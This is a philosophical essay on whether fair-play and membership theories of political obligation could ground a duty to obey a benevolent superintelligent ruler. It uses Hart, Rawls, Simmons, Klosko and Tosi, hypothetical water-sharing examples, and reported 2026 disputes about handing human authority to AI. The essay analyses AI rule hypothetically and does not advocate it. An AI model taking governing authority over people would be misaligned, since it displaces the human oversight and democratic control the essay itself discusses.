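# Fair Play, Membership and the Duty to Obey a Nonhuman Ruler

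## Political obligation and the case of a nonhuman ruler

A political obligation is a moral duty to obey the law of one's own polity because it is the law. The phrase apparently dates from lectures that the philosopher T. H. Green gave at Oxford in 1879–80, but the problem is ancient. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates, whom an Athenian jury has condemned to death, refuses his friends' offer to help him escape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), he gives at least four kinds of reason. By living in Athens so long, he has in effect agreed to obey its laws. He owes those laws his birth and upbringing, much as a child owes its father. Escaping would be unfair to fellow citizens who have borne the burden of obeying. Finally, he argues that a city cannot survive if private individuals set its verdicts aside.

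Socrates' remarks about upbringing and fairness anticipate two modern theories of the duty to obey. The first bases the duty on membership of a community, and the second bases it on fair play among people who cooperate. Philosophers developed both theories with human states in mind. They have published little on whether either theory could justify a duty to obey when the ruler is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking.

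### What a political obligation is

Because the duty is moral, it gives people a reason to act regardless of what they want. It is also what philosophers call content-independent, meaning that it applies to the law as such, whatever the merits of a particular law. Most people have ample reason not to commit murder whether or not a statute forbids it, so political obligation is easier to examine in laws against otherwise innocent acts, such as keeping a shop open after ten at night. Law often goes beyond morality in this way, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* points out that a political obligation is then the only moral reason to comply.

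Philosophers disagree about how strictly to take content-independence, which matters for fair play in particular. Laura Valentini, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, holds that whatever justifies the law's authority must still be present when the content of the law changes. She thinks consent can pass this test but fair play cannot, presumably because people can promise to obey before they know what the law will be, whereas fairness depends on what a given rule does for the people who follow it. George Klosko, who defends a version of fair play, would drop the requirement.

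Defenders of political obligation usually claim that it is general, meaning that it covers all the law in a jurisdiction and everyone who lives there. The law may still require different things of different people. If a state requires only men to register for the draft, men and women can have the same political obligation, which is to do whatever the law requires of each of them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thinks that no existing state has authority this general, and that the law has authority only over some people and on some matters.

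The duty is also particular, in that people owe it to their own polity and not to good government wherever it occurs. A. John Simmons, whose 1979 analysis made this a standard requirement, asked what binds a person to one political community among many. A Norwegian may admire Portuguese law and have some reason to support it from a distance without owing Portugal a citizen's obedience. Explaining this particularity is the main difficulty for theories that base the duty to obey entirely on a natural duty of justice, which requires everyone to support just institutions that apply to them, whether or not they have joined anything.

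Nobody in the current debate thinks the duty is absolute. Raz holds that a law with authority gives a person a reason to obey and also excludes some of the reasons they could otherwise have acted on. His critics treat the law as one weighty reason among others. Both accounts allow that a person can have a political obligation and still be right, all things considered, to disobey. For example, a driver who has a duty to obey traffic law can still be right to run a red light to get a dying passenger to hospital.

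A legal obligation is different from a moral duty to obey. The residents of a country have a legal obligation to pay a tax if its legal system requires them to, even if the regime is so tyrannical or inept that nobody has a moral duty to comply. An AI government could therefore create legal obligations as long as it had working courts and rules that people generally followed. The threat of punishment does not create a moral duty either. It may be an excellent reason to obey, and a ruler able to detect almost every offense would strengthen that reason, but the victim of an armed robber has the same kind of reason to hand over a wallet.

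Legitimacy, meaning here a ruler's moral right to govern, is harder to separate from the duty to obey. Robert Paul Wolff defined authority as "the right to command, and correlatively, the right to be obeyed", so on his definition anyone with the right to command is also owed obedience. He thought that only a unanimous direct democracy could have this authority over its citizens. But a right to govern need not include a right to be obeyed. A ruler might do nothing wrong by running hospitals and stopping assaults, even if a person who ignored one of its minor rules also did nothing wrong. Philosophical anarchists deny that existing states have a general right to be obeyed, but they do not infer that anyone should abolish those states.

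People would also have a strong reason to obey a superintelligence because it would know better than they do. Some philosophers explain the authority of law in this way, as a justified claim that subjects should defer to the state's judgment about what they already have reason to do. The argument is powerful in the case of a superintelligence, since a person who follows its directions on vaccines or flood defenses will probably do better than one who works things out alone. But patients who ignore a good doctor are foolish without usually wronging the doctor. Expertise is also a reason to defer only where it is relevant, and many laws settle questions on which it is unclear that anyone is an expert, such as how to divide a tax burden. A superintelligence's better knowledge would therefore not be enough on its own to give people a duty to obey its laws.

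### Why consent does not supply the duty

The simplest basis for a duty to obey is agreement. People who freely swear allegiance to a state plausibly take on a duty to obey it, and even most skeptics about political obligation agree. But few people have ever done this. In the seventeenth century, John Locke tried to extend consent to everyone else by treating a person's mere presence in a territory as tacit agreement to its government. The Scottish philosopher David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that this is like saying a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

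Consent requires that a person know what the act means and be able to refuse without unbearable hardship. Hume's passenger meets neither condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies both conditions to ordinary residence, which also fails them. Most people don't realize that they are agreeing to anything by staying where they were born, and emigration is impossible for some and ruinous for others. Hume's example was a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages.

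Voting seems a more promising form of consent, because a voter knowingly takes part in a procedure for giving someone power. But every democracy contains people who cannot or do not vote, and a theory that exempts all of them fails to explain a general duty to obey. Adding that everyone *would* have agreed if asked does not help, because a hypothetical contract, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin put it, "is no contract at all".

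These difficulties would be worse under an AI government. If it ruled the whole planet, there would be nowhere to emigrate to. A founding referendum might bind those who voted for it, and arguably those who accepted the procedure and lost, but it could not bind people who abstained or children born later. In *Handing over humanity*, an essay about the futures that people in the AI industry describe to her, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) finds it hard to see where most of humanity's consent would come in.

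Fairness and membership attracted philosophers as grounds for obligation because neither requires anyone's agreement. Under the fair-play principle, which H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls formulated, people who benefit from others' restraint in a cooperative scheme owe them similar restraint. Dworkin proposed instead that political obligation is associative, a duty that people have because of a role or membership, whether or not they chose it, as a daughter has duties to her parents. On either theory, Hume's passenger might have obligations when he wakes, either because he owes a turn at the pumps to the people who have kept the ship afloat or because he has become a member of the crew.

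### The nonhuman ruler

From here on, "nonhuman ruler" means a superintelligence that makes and enforces general rules for humans without being a fellow member of their community. It is benevolent, so its rules aim at the good of the people under them. It is competent enough that the rules usually achieve this, and effective enough that most people comply. Nobody elected it. It also carries none of the burdens it places on others, since it pays no taxes and gives up nothing when it tells people to use less water.

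These are assumptions, not forecasts, and they do not answer Teslo's doubt that anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent. They are meant to remove reasons for disobedience that would apply equally to a human government. We don't need a theory of political obligation to explain why people may resist a cruel ruler or ignore an incompetent one. If people still owe no obedience to a ruler that governs well and means well, the explanation must lie in its relationship to them, which is the part of the problem that theories of fairness and membership address.

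People who build AI now seriously debate whether it should rule. On November 25, 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She connected this view to past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz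 (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejected the denial.

Amodei's distinction is useful whatever one thinks of the dispute, because an AI that drives a car makes no law for anyone. But AIs that would make law differ greatly from one another, and the two theories may not treat them alike. The three kinds of ruler described next were devised for this report rather than taken from the literature. The same is true of any application of a theory to them for which the text names no author.

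A *coordinating ruler* makes rules that produce benefits only because humans restrain themselves. For example, a valley's river might last through a dry summer if no farm takes more than a certain amount of water. The ruler would work out and announce each farm's limit, but the river would last only because the farmers kept to those limits.

A *providing ruler* produces the benefits by itself, without requiring people to restrain themselves. It desalinates seawater with its own machines and pipes more fresh water into the valley than the farms can use. It may still issue rules, perhaps about which crops to plant or where to build, but a farmer who breaks them is not living off his neighbors' sacrifices, because the water supply required none.

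A *supervising ruler* has the final say over human courts and assemblies that otherwise operate as before. People in the valley elect a water board, whose members debate and vote on the shares, and the ruler can annul the result. It might do so every month or once in a generation.

Fair play depends on the restraint of other people, which is present under a coordinating ruler but, at first sight, mostly absent under a providing one. Theories of membership base the duty to obey on people's relationships and how they run their common life, so they may fit a supervising ruler best, though much depends on how much control the veto takes away from people. An actual AI government would probably mix the kinds. It might coordinate water use and provide defense entirely by itself, and then people could have a duty to obey some of its rules but not others. That would already fall short of political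 obligation in the full sense, which covers the whole body of law.

### Obedience to the ruler and obedience to one another

If a farmer in the coordinating ruler's valley pumps extra water at night, he may wrong the ruler, whose rule he breaks, or the neighbors who keep to their shares, or both. Whether subjects owe obedience to the ruler and whether they owe it to one another are separate questions, and an argument may settle only one of them.

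This distinction can be drawn from the literature on human states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "political" in "political obligation" can refer either to the status that gives a person the duty, that of a citizen or member, or to the entity to which the person owes it. Margaret Gilbert understands political obligations as what members of a polity owe one another through a joint commitment, and she thinks these obligations can exist even if the commitment was coerced or the laws are unjust. Critics ask why a promise made at gunpoint should give anyone a reason to keep it. Their objection concerns how such obligations arise, so it does not rule out the idea that a person could owe obedience to fellow citizens.

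The direction of the duty determines who may complain of a breach and who may forgive one. If the farmer owes his restraint to his neighbors, they could agree to let him take more this year because his well has failed, and the ruler would have no grievance of its own, but their permission would change nothing if he owed it to the ruler. Duties among neighbors could also continue after the superintelligence that first set the shares lost power, provided that the sharing went on, whereas a duty to that ruler would presumably end with its rule.

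The ruler's rules still matter to what neighbors owe each other. Farmers who owe one another restraint need to know how much, and if everyone plans around the ruler's figures, a farmer does his part by keeping to them. He could therefore have a moral duty to do exactly what the ruler tells him without owing the ruler anything. This possibility is easy to miss in a human democracy, because the legislators who vote for a tax also pay it, and obeying the government looks much the same as obeying one's fellow citizens. Hart in effect chose between the two when he formulated the fair-play principle in 1955, writing that the right to one's submission to the rules belongs to the others who have submitted to them.

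## The fair-play principle and its conditions

Hart set out the principle in the essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (later published in Portuguese as *Existem direitos naturais?*, 2022). He argued that when people restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they can claim similar restraint from anyone who has benefited. Hart called this relationship "mutuality of restrictions" and regarded political society as its most complex example.

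A political society's rules may give officials the authority to enforce obedience and make further rules. Hart recognized that this creates legal rights and duties, but he thought people still owe the moral duty of obedience to the other cooperating members rather than to the officials. On this view, a tax inspector enforces a claim that belongs to the other taxpayers.

Utilitarians hold that people should obey because disobedience does harm, either directly or by making further disobedience more likely. Hart objected that this leaves out the relationship between the people involved. In his view, members owe one another restraint because the others have restrained themselves, and not just because the others are people it would be wrong to hurt. He thought social contract theorists had understood this relationship better but had mistaken it for a promise.

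### The argument from equal freedom

Hart argued that if there are any moral rights, there is at least one natural right, the equal right of everyone to be free. Under this right, others may not coerce or restrain an adult capable of choice, except to prevent coercion or restraint, and he may do anything that does not coerce or restrain other people and is not meant to injure them.

The step from equal freedom to fair play depends on what a right is. For Hart, to have a right is to have a moral justification for limiting someone else's freedom, which is different from benefiting from what that person does. If a man promises a friend that he will look after the friend's aging mother, the mother benefits, but the friend holds the right. Only the friend can insist on the promise or release the man from it.

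If everyone starts out equally free, any claim to control another person needs a justification that respects that equality. When someone makes a promise, he uses his own freedom to create the claim against him. Mutual restrictions involve no such choice, so Hart appealed to fairness to justify them. Suppose that farmers in a dry valley, with no superintelligence directing them, limit what they take from a river. They give up some freedom, while a neighbor who relies on the river they have preserved but pumps as much as he likes gives up none. Requiring him to observe the same limits restricts everyone in the group equally and so leaves them equally free.

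Michael Green questions the starting point of equal freedom in *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of course notes from Pomona College. He agrees that promises make sense only if people have some freedom to give up, but he does not see why they must have it equally, since people at different levels of a hierarchy can also make promises to one another. The doubt is more serious for fair play than for promising, because a duty to restore equality assumes that people were already entitled to it.

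Equal freedom also cannot be the whole explanation. A shepherd in the hills who never uses the river is freer than the farmers who ration it, yet he doesn't seem to owe them anything. Unlike the neighbor with the pump, he gets nothing from their restraint. Most of the later debate has been about the role of benefit in the principle, especially how a person must have obtained a benefit to owe something for it.

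### Rawls's conditions and his change of mind

Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, pointed out that Hart had left much open, including what counts as an enterprise and whether everyone who benefits has to contribute. Rawls had offered a fuller version of the principle in his 1964 essay *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play*, with six conditions that the farmers' scheme can illustrate.

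Rationing must be mutually beneficial, leaving the farmers better off than if everyone pumped freely. It must be just, which would rule out a scheme that reserved most of the water for one family. The benefit must depend on the cooperation of everyone, or nearly everyone. Cooperation must require a sacrifice from each farmer, or at least some restriction of his liberty. Free riding must be possible, so that a farmer who knows the others will keep to their limits could exceed his own and still share in the gain. Finally, a farmer has a duty to do his part only once he has accepted the benefits of the scheme.

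The last condition departs from Hart, who required only that a person benefit. Simmons illustrates the difference with a man whom a mad doctor kidnaps and injects with an experimental drug. The drug makes him much stronger and more intelligent. He has benefited, but it would be absurd to say that he accepted the benefit or owes the doctor anything for it.

Rawls later concluded that acceptance was too rare to support a general duty to obey the law. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), he kept the principle and even derived the duty to keep promises from it. But he wrote that there is "no political obligation, strictly speaking, for citizens generally", because it is unclear what act is supposed to bind an ordinary citizen or who has performed it. He thought fairness did bind officeholders, as well as better-placed citizens who have advanced their own aims within the system, and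 he called this another sense of *noblesse oblige*. For everyone else, the main reason to comply was now the natural duty of justice. He also held that nobody can acquire an obligation of fairness to an autocratic or arbitrary government, whatever they have accepted from it.

Rawls used "obligation" more narrowly than most writers do, to cover only moral requirements that arise from voluntary acts. He therefore denied only that fair play is the reason most citizens of a just state ought to obey its laws, not that they ought to obey them.

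### Whether the scheme must be just and need everyone's help

Simmons thought two of Rawls's 1964 conditions were unnecessary. One was that the scheme must be just. Rawls had supported this condition mainly by comparison with promises, noting that an extorted promise is void from the start. But extortion voids a promise by making it involuntary, and people can voluntarily accept benefits from an unjust institution. Simmons therefore tried to construct better arguments for Rawls. Perhaps nobody can have a duty to support something immoral. In that case the condition should exclude all schemes with immoral aims, not only unjust ones. But considerations of fair play seem to apply even to criminal conspiracies. A bank robber who skips his turn as lookout and still takes his cut has treated his partners unfairly, even though the robbery itself was wrong.

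A more promising argument is that it seems wrong to demand a full contribution from someone who receives less than a full share of the benefits. Simmons agreed, but he observed that this protects only the person who gets too little, and does not excuse a member of the same unjust scheme who gets everything due to him. He suggested making burdens proportional to benefits, so that a person with a small share would owe only a small contribution. Those whom an unjust scheme favors would then owe the most to the people who sacrifice for them, but the injustice would also give them a reason to oppose the scheme, and this reason could outweigh the duty.

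Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, answers the point about criminals by considering a hired killer who takes the money and then does nothing. Perhaps the contract gave the client no moral right, or perhaps it gave the killer a duty that the duty not to murder easily outweighs. Philosophers do not abandon the principle of consent because of such cases, and Tosi thinks defenders of fair play can give the same two answers. He also notes that most of them require only reasonable justice, which allows for imperfect rules.

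Simmons also rejected the condition that nearly everyone must need to cooperate for the scheme to work. He imagined a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to preserve water pressure, even though half the members could water theirs without lowering it. The ban is inefficient, but once it is in place, a member who turns on his sprinkler while his neighbors leave theirs off is still taking advantage of them. Free riding is more dangerous, and may therefore be worse, when a scheme needs everyone, but Simmons thought the danger had nothing to do with its unfairness. He also used the example to reply to M. B. E. Smith, who had argued that failing to cooperate is unfair only if it deprives someone else of a benefit.

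Michael Huemer, a philosophical anarchist, ties the duty much more closely to results. In a case Tosi discusses, a lifeboat is taking on water, and most of the passengers want a man named Bob to devise a plan. Bob tells everyone to bail, to pray to Poseidon, to whip themselves with belts, and to pay $50 each to Sally, who helped him get elected. Most passengers do all four. Huemer thinks fairness requires a passenger only to bail, because the other three rules do nothing to keep the boat afloat.

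One could agree with Simmons about the lawns and with Huemer about the prayers. Water pressure depends on enough people leaving their sprinklers off, though not on everyone doing so, whereas prayer doesn't make a boat any lighter. But Tosi thinks that even useless rules can bind, because people who need to cooperate often disagree about what works. Suppose that the boat will sink unless several people bail, and that no passenger will follow anyone else's favorite rule without a moral assurance that the others will follow hers. If apparently useless rules never bind anyone, nobody can give that assurance, and they all drown. Tosi therefore requires the system of rules as a whole to be effective, not each rule by itself. His reply is persuasive about rules that people accept to reach an agreement. It does less to justify the payment to Sally, which looks like a favor to an ally of the man in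 charge, although a requirement of fair distribution might exclude that payment anyway.

### Nozick's loudspeakers and Jones's well

Robert Nozick rejected the principle altogether in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his best-known example, which Simmons recounts, some residents of a neighborhood of 365 adults find a public-address system and decide to use it for entertainment. They post a list assigning each adult one day to play records, read news bulletins and tell amusing stories. For 138 days, everyone takes their assigned turn. One resident has sometimes opened a window to listen, and has enjoyed some of the music and a few of the jokes. Nozick thinks this resident has no duty to give up a day when their turn comes, and might well prefer a free day and no broadcasts to a year of broadcasts and a day's work.

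Nozick used the example to make two objections. The first is that the entertainment may be worth less to the resident than the day he has to give up. Nozick suggested that the principle should at least require a person's benefits to outweigh the burden of doing his share. But he did not think this was enough, because someone who barely gained from the broadcasts would still have to do as much as the enthusiasts. His second objection is that nobody asked for the broadcasts. If a group could create duties by conferring benefits, it could throw books into people's houses and then demand payment for them. Nozick concluded that nobody has to contribute to such schemes unless they have agreed to.

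Proportional burdens partly answer the complaint that the burden is too great. Simmons wondered whether the scheme would seem so objectionable if it required an hour of broadcasting from the reluctant resident and a day and a half from each enthusiast, though he thought there might be no clear answer. George Klosko's reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that loudspeaker entertainment is worth too little to create any duty.

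Simmons replied mainly to the second complaint. He thought Hart and Rawls had meant to bind only participants, and the resident is an innocent bystander around whom other people have built a scheme. But if people become participants by agreeing to take part, their agreement already gives them a duty, and fair play adds nothing to consent.

To show that someone can take part without agreeing, Simmons described another neighborhood project. The tap water has gone bad, and a meeting votes to dig a public well, which the residents will pay for and maintain. Jones votes against it and announces that he wants nothing to do with it. The others dig the well without him. Soon he envies their clean water, and every night he takes some home from the well, knowing that nobody will miss it. Jones has refused to consent, but he is plainly free riding. Simmons thinks that he now has a duty to do his part,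 because he became a participant when he accepted the benefit.

Some philosophers still suspect that consent explains such cases. Jiafeng Zhu, whom Tosi discusses, considers a railway that has no ticket barriers and trusts passengers to buy tickets from a machine. Zhu thinks that a passenger who boards has tacitly agreed to pay, much as a diner does by ordering a meal. Tosi replies that walking past the ticket machine and getting on the train could hardly be a clearer sign of *not* agreeing to pay. The passenger does have a duty to pay, but it cannot come from an agreement he so obviously rejects.

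### Accepting a benefit

The difference between Jones and Nozick's resident must now lie in whether each accepted the benefit. According to Simmons, a person can accept a benefit either by trying to get it and succeeding or by taking it willingly and knowingly. Jones, who walks to the well with a bucket, does both.

How easily people can accept a benefit depends on its kind. Simmons called benefits "readily available" if people can easily avoid them, and "open" if people can avoid them only at considerable inconvenience. If Nozick's neighbors had put on live shows in a rented building in the middle of town, the entertainment would have been readily available, because anyone could have stayed away. Entertainment from loudspeakers in the street is open, because a resident can escape it only by staying indoors with the windows shut. The police provide both kinds of benefit. A homeowner can ask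 them to watch the house while the family is away, but their ordinary patrols protect everyone in the area, and people can avoid this protection only by leaving.

Most of what governments provide is open in this sense, including the rule of law, military defense and pollution control. People don't seek out these benefits, so they can accept them only in the second way, by taking them willingly and knowingly. Simmons thought that to do this, a person must not regard the benefit as forced on him or think that its burdens outweigh its value, and he must understand that it comes from other people's cooperation.

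This strict view of acceptance conflicts with some ordinary judgments about free riding, as Simmons acknowledged. He imagined a neighborhood that expects its tenants to spend part of the weekend maintaining community property. Two tenants refuse. Oscar likes crabgrass and scraggly bushes and hates what the neighbors are doing, so nobody thinks he is exploiting them. Willie enjoys the tidy streets as much as anyone, but he would rather live in an ugly neighborhood than give up his weekends. Since he does not think the benefit is worth the work, he has not accepted it on the strict view, but the neighbors would still call him a free rider.

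Simmons thought the neighbors would be wrong, and he compared Willie with a salesman called Sam. Sam spends eight hours a day selling in the neighborhood and enjoys its appearance while he works. Willie is away at work all week and may get about forty hours of enjoyment if he stays home on weekends. It would be laughable for the neighborhood council to order Sam to weed the verges, even if the residents were so fond of him that they had made him an honorary member. Willie became a member in much the same way, by a council vote, and has made no more of a commitment than Sam, so Simmons concluded that Willie has no duty either.

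The comparison is effective against the idea that benefiting is enough, because Sam benefits as much as Willie. It less clearly answers the complaint against Willie. Someone who still thinks Willie owes his neighbors something may be influenced by his living among them, which Sam does not. That reason would be based on membership, as the other theory is.

When Simmons turned to actual states, he found few people with the attitudes that acceptance requires. Many citizens barely notice the benefits of government. Others think the benefits are not worth the high taxes, military service or intrusive laws, and many regard public services as something they buy from the government with their taxes. He concluded that fair play could account for very few citizens' political obligations, and probably none, even in democracies, which he considered the only states to which the principle might apply.

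His account has the uncomfortable consequence that two people may live on the same street under the same police protection, yet one may escape the duty because he resents his tax bill or has never thought about where public order comes from. Tosi agrees that acceptance depends on people's will rather than their behavior, although he thinks that merely receiving a benefit is sometimes enough to create the duty. He adds that some fair-play theorists hold that people whose ignorance is their own fault may still have the duty.

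### Duties without acceptance

Richard Dagger tries to extend the duty to more people than Simmons does, without going as far as Hart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks Simmons distinguishes too sharply between receiving benefits and accepting them. Many people neither passively receive a benefit nor knowingly take it, but actively take part in a cooperative practice without being fully aware that they are acquiring a duty. A motorist who waits at red lights and relies on other drivers to do the same may never have thought of traffic as a joint enterprise, but he still takes part in it. Dagger's view also explains why Nozick's resident has no duty, since a person who only overhears the broadcasts is not taking part in them.

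But taking part in a practice can look the same as merely complying with its rules. The encyclopedia describes an objection by Durning, who compares people who obey "because the law says to do it" with people who merely happen to do what the law requires. If both produce the same benefits, the benefits don't show that anyone is cooperating, and there may be no cooperators to whom a beneficiary owes anything. Defenders of fair play could reply that a society would not last long if all its members saw themselves as customers and complied only under threat. Still, Dagger's view requires some way to tell participants from people who are just avoiding a fine.

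Klosko drops the requirement of acceptance for public goods such as national defense. In *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* (2020), he agrees that acceptance matters for goods that a scheme can withhold from people. His example is Alice, who goes to a potluck supper without a dish and eats what her neighbors have brought. But nobody can accept national defense in the way that Alice accepts food. For public goods, he proposes three conditions instead. The good must be worth the effort that recipients have to put into providing it. It must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning that we can assume it is indispensable to a satisfactory life. And the scheme must distribute its benefits and burdens fairly.

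The second condition is meant to replace acceptance. Klosko describes Anne, whom the people in Community C protect from attack through burdensome efforts. Since she could not live an acceptable life without defense, we can presume that she would take on considerable burdens to get it if she had to. Her duty comes from the need to make a fair return to the people who protect her, not from this imaginary choice. The same condition excludes Nozick's loudspeakers, because people can live satisfactory lives without them.

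Dropping the acceptance condition makes the requirement of fair distribution more important. On Simmons's view, people whom a scheme treats unfairly may refuse its benefits and so avoid any duty. Anne cannot refuse defense, so if the scheme treats her unfairly, only the requirement of fair distribution protects her from having to support it. By themselves, the three conditions cover only laws that help supply indispensable goods. They plainly apply to taxes for defense, but extending them to a law on shop hours would take a further argument.

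Simmons replied in 2005 that Klosko's theory was "not really a fairness theory at all". He thought that modern societies were too large and impersonal to be cooperative schemes in the required sense, and that Klosko's argument depended on how badly people need the goods that states provide. If so, the theory relied on an unstated natural duty to help supply essential goods locally. John Horton and Leslie Green have made similar criticisms. Green adds that fairness forbids people to jump the subway turnstile but leaves them free to walk instead.

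Klosko dismisses the subway example because riders choose to use the subway, whereas nobody chooses to be defended. He answers the charge about natural duties by varying the case of Anne to argue that the duty depends on receiving the benefit. Ben, unlike Anne, lives outside the area that Community C defends. If the duty were simply to provide essential goods to other people, Anne and Ben would have it equally, but the members of C seem to have a much stronger complaint against Anne if neither contributes. Carl lives in another country, D-land, which defends him, so he owes his duty to contribute to defense to the people of D-land.

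Klosko also argues that natural duties to help others are usually too weak to explain what states demand. Someone ought to pull a drowning person out of a swimming pool even if it ruins her shoes, but she does not have to run into a collapsing building to save him. States, however, impose heavy taxes and sometimes send people to war. Reciprocity can explain why a person might have to bear such burdens, because others have borne comparable burdens for that person's benefit.

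These cases support the claim that receiving a benefit can affect *whom* a person owes, but they do less to show that an unchosen benefit can create a duty at all, which Simmons doubts. He could accept that Anne would be the more natural person to ask for help and still deny that either she or Ben has a duty of fairness. Because his version of the natural duty is local, it might also distinguish between them, though Klosko complains that Simmons never explains why it should be local. The force of the cases depends largely on how one reacts to Anne's, and Simmons does not share Klosko's reaction.

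### What makes free riding wrong

Tosi thinks that playing fair means treating oneself as subject to the same rules as everyone else in the scheme, not balancing what one puts in against what one gets out, as most of these arguments assume. A basketball game between a rich school and a poor one can be fair even if one team arrived on an uncomfortable bus, but not if one team has to shoot at a smaller rim. The passenger who boards the train without a ticket relies on the other passengers' fares, but he acts wrongly because he claims a liberty that they have given up.

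On this account fair play resembles consent. An agreement has terms that specify what each side must do, and the parties commit themselves to those terms by some act. In fair play the rules of the scheme take the place of the terms, and accepting the benefit takes the place of signing. Tosi uses this comparison to answer Zhu and others, who ask why the fare dodger, even if he owes his fellow passengers something, must make it up to them by following the rules. He could sweep the platform instead, and sweep a little longer if the freedom to choose his contribution is an extra benefit. Tosi replies that nobody would accept this from a party to a contract. A builder who has agreed to repair a roof cannot paint the fence instead on the grounds that the work is worth the same.

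Tosi finds further support in a remark by Rawls, who wrote in 1964 that the benefit of a scheme results from everyone's effort and so belongs to no one until there is some understanding about how to share it. Tosi treats the rules as a standing offer from the joint owners. Anyone may use what they have produced, but only on the stated terms, and a person who takes it and contributes in some other way has ignored the offer and imposed his own terms. The argument suits train seats and well water, which a group can own and offer to others. Clean air and public order are harder to see as things on offer, because nobody can turn them down.

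Because Tosi's account depends so heavily on rules, he disagrees with Simmons, who saw no reason why a scheme must have them. This disagreement affects even the case of Jones. Daniel McDermott had objected that Jones would owe just as much if a single private owner had dug the well, so cooperation cannot be the source of the duty. Tosi accepts the point. As he understands the story, the scheme had no rule that allowed latecomers to join on certain terms, so Jones may owe compensation for taking other people's property, but he has not violated fair play. This reading is open to question, since the meeting in Simmons's story did decide that members of the neighborhood would pay for the well, and Jones was one of them. Tosi says something similar about people who listen to public radio and never donate. They are free riding, but they break no rule about contributing, so whatever is wrong with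 their behavior is not a breach of fair play.

He admits that his account makes duties of fair play harder to establish. Besides a person or institution that produces benefits, there must be public rules that specify what newcomers owe, and following those rules must place some burden on the participants. A person who gives nothing back to a producer who bore no burden may be ungrateful but has not treated anyone unfairly.

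The following list combines the conditions that these writers have proposed and marks the disputed ones.

1. The benefits come from a cooperative enterprise. This is disputed in two respects. Simmons requires a common plan or purpose of which people are conscious, while Klosko thinks that a large modern society can qualify without one. Tosi also leaves open whether a single person who made fair rules and followed them could be enough.
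2. Rules determine what each person has to do. This is disputed. Hart, Rawls and Tosi include the condition, but Simmons sees no need for it.
3. Participants make a sacrifice or give up some liberty. Hart, Rawls, Simmons, Klosko and Tosi all include this.
4. The scheme benefits its participants, and what a person gains is worth the cost of doing his part. There is broad agreement on this, although philosophers differ over whether the person's own valuation settles what the benefit is worth.
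5. Someone could enjoy the benefits without contributing. This is not in dispute, since otherwise nobody could free ride.
6. The scheme needs nearly everyone to cooperate. This is disputed. Rawls required it in 1964, and Simmons rejects it because of the lawn-watering case. Huemer asks instead whether the particular person's contribution would help.
7. The scheme is just, or at least reasonably just. This is disputed. Rawls and Tosi require it, whereas Simmons would only adjust what each person owes to the share that he receives.
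8. The person has accepted the benefits. This is the most disputed condition. Rawls and Simmons require acceptance, Dagger thinks that active participation is enough, and Hart asked only that the person benefit. Klosko replaces acceptance with the requirement that the goods be indispensable to a satisfactory life.

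## Whether rule by a superintelligence is a cooperative scheme

Whether rule by a superintelligence is a cooperative scheme depends largely on whether its benefits come from people's restraint. A simple numerical example of an imaginary town illustrates the difference.

### A town that shares an aquifer

Suppose 1,000 households draw water from an aquifer that will run dry if they all pump as much as they like. A household that keeps to a monthly limit loses $30 a month in dead lawns and short showers. The water it leaves in the ground is worth 8 cents a month to every household, including itself. If all 1,000 keep to the limit, each gains 1,000 × $0.08 = $80 a month and loses $30, so each is $50 a month better off than if none did.

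No household can earn this gain alone, since limiting its own pumping costs it $30 and returns 8 cents. A household that ignores the limit while the other 999 observe it receives 999 × $0.08 = $79.92 at no cost. Each neighbor loses only 8 cents and would hardly notice, but the town loses $80 worth of water so that one household can save $30. As long as at least 376 households keep to the limit, they still do better than if everyone pumped freely.

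Now suppose that a coordinating ruler measures the aquifer, calculates the limit and announces it, but drinks no water and gives up nothing. Its subjects still owe one another restraint. The household that ignores the limit is still free riding, because its $79.92 comes from 999 neighbors who have let their lawns die. Hart gave the right to similar restraint to the people who have restrained themselves, and he did not require the rule-maker to be one of them. If a hydrologist from another county had calculated the same limit for a fee, nobody would excuse the household because she waters her own lawn.

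### Water that needs no restraint

A providing ruler builds a desalination plant instead. Its machines send each household water worth $80 a month, however much anyone pumps. A household that limited its pumping would still lose $30, but nobody would gain even 8 cents. Since nobody benefits from anyone else's restraint, Hart's condition fails, and the households have no fair-play duty to each other to limit their pumping.

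This depends on the plant needing nothing from the people it serves. If a tax of $30 per household funded it, the taxpayers would be producing the water, much as they did when they let their lawns die, and a household that evaded the tax would be free riding on them. The ruler would then be a coordinating one with respect to the tax.

Suppose next that the providing ruler keeps the old limits in force even though they no longer serve any purpose, perhaps because it thinks thrift is good for people. Of the 1,000 households, 999 obey and end up with $50 each, while one ignores the limit and keeps the full $80. That household is $30 better off than its neighbors, the same advantage the defector had when the town depended on the aquifer, and they may resent it. But its water comes from the machines and would keep coming if all 1,000 households ignored the limit, so it has taken nothing that their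 sacrifices produced. The obedient households together give up $29,970 a month needlessly. If the unequal burdens are a problem, the sensible remedy is for those households to stop obeying the limit.

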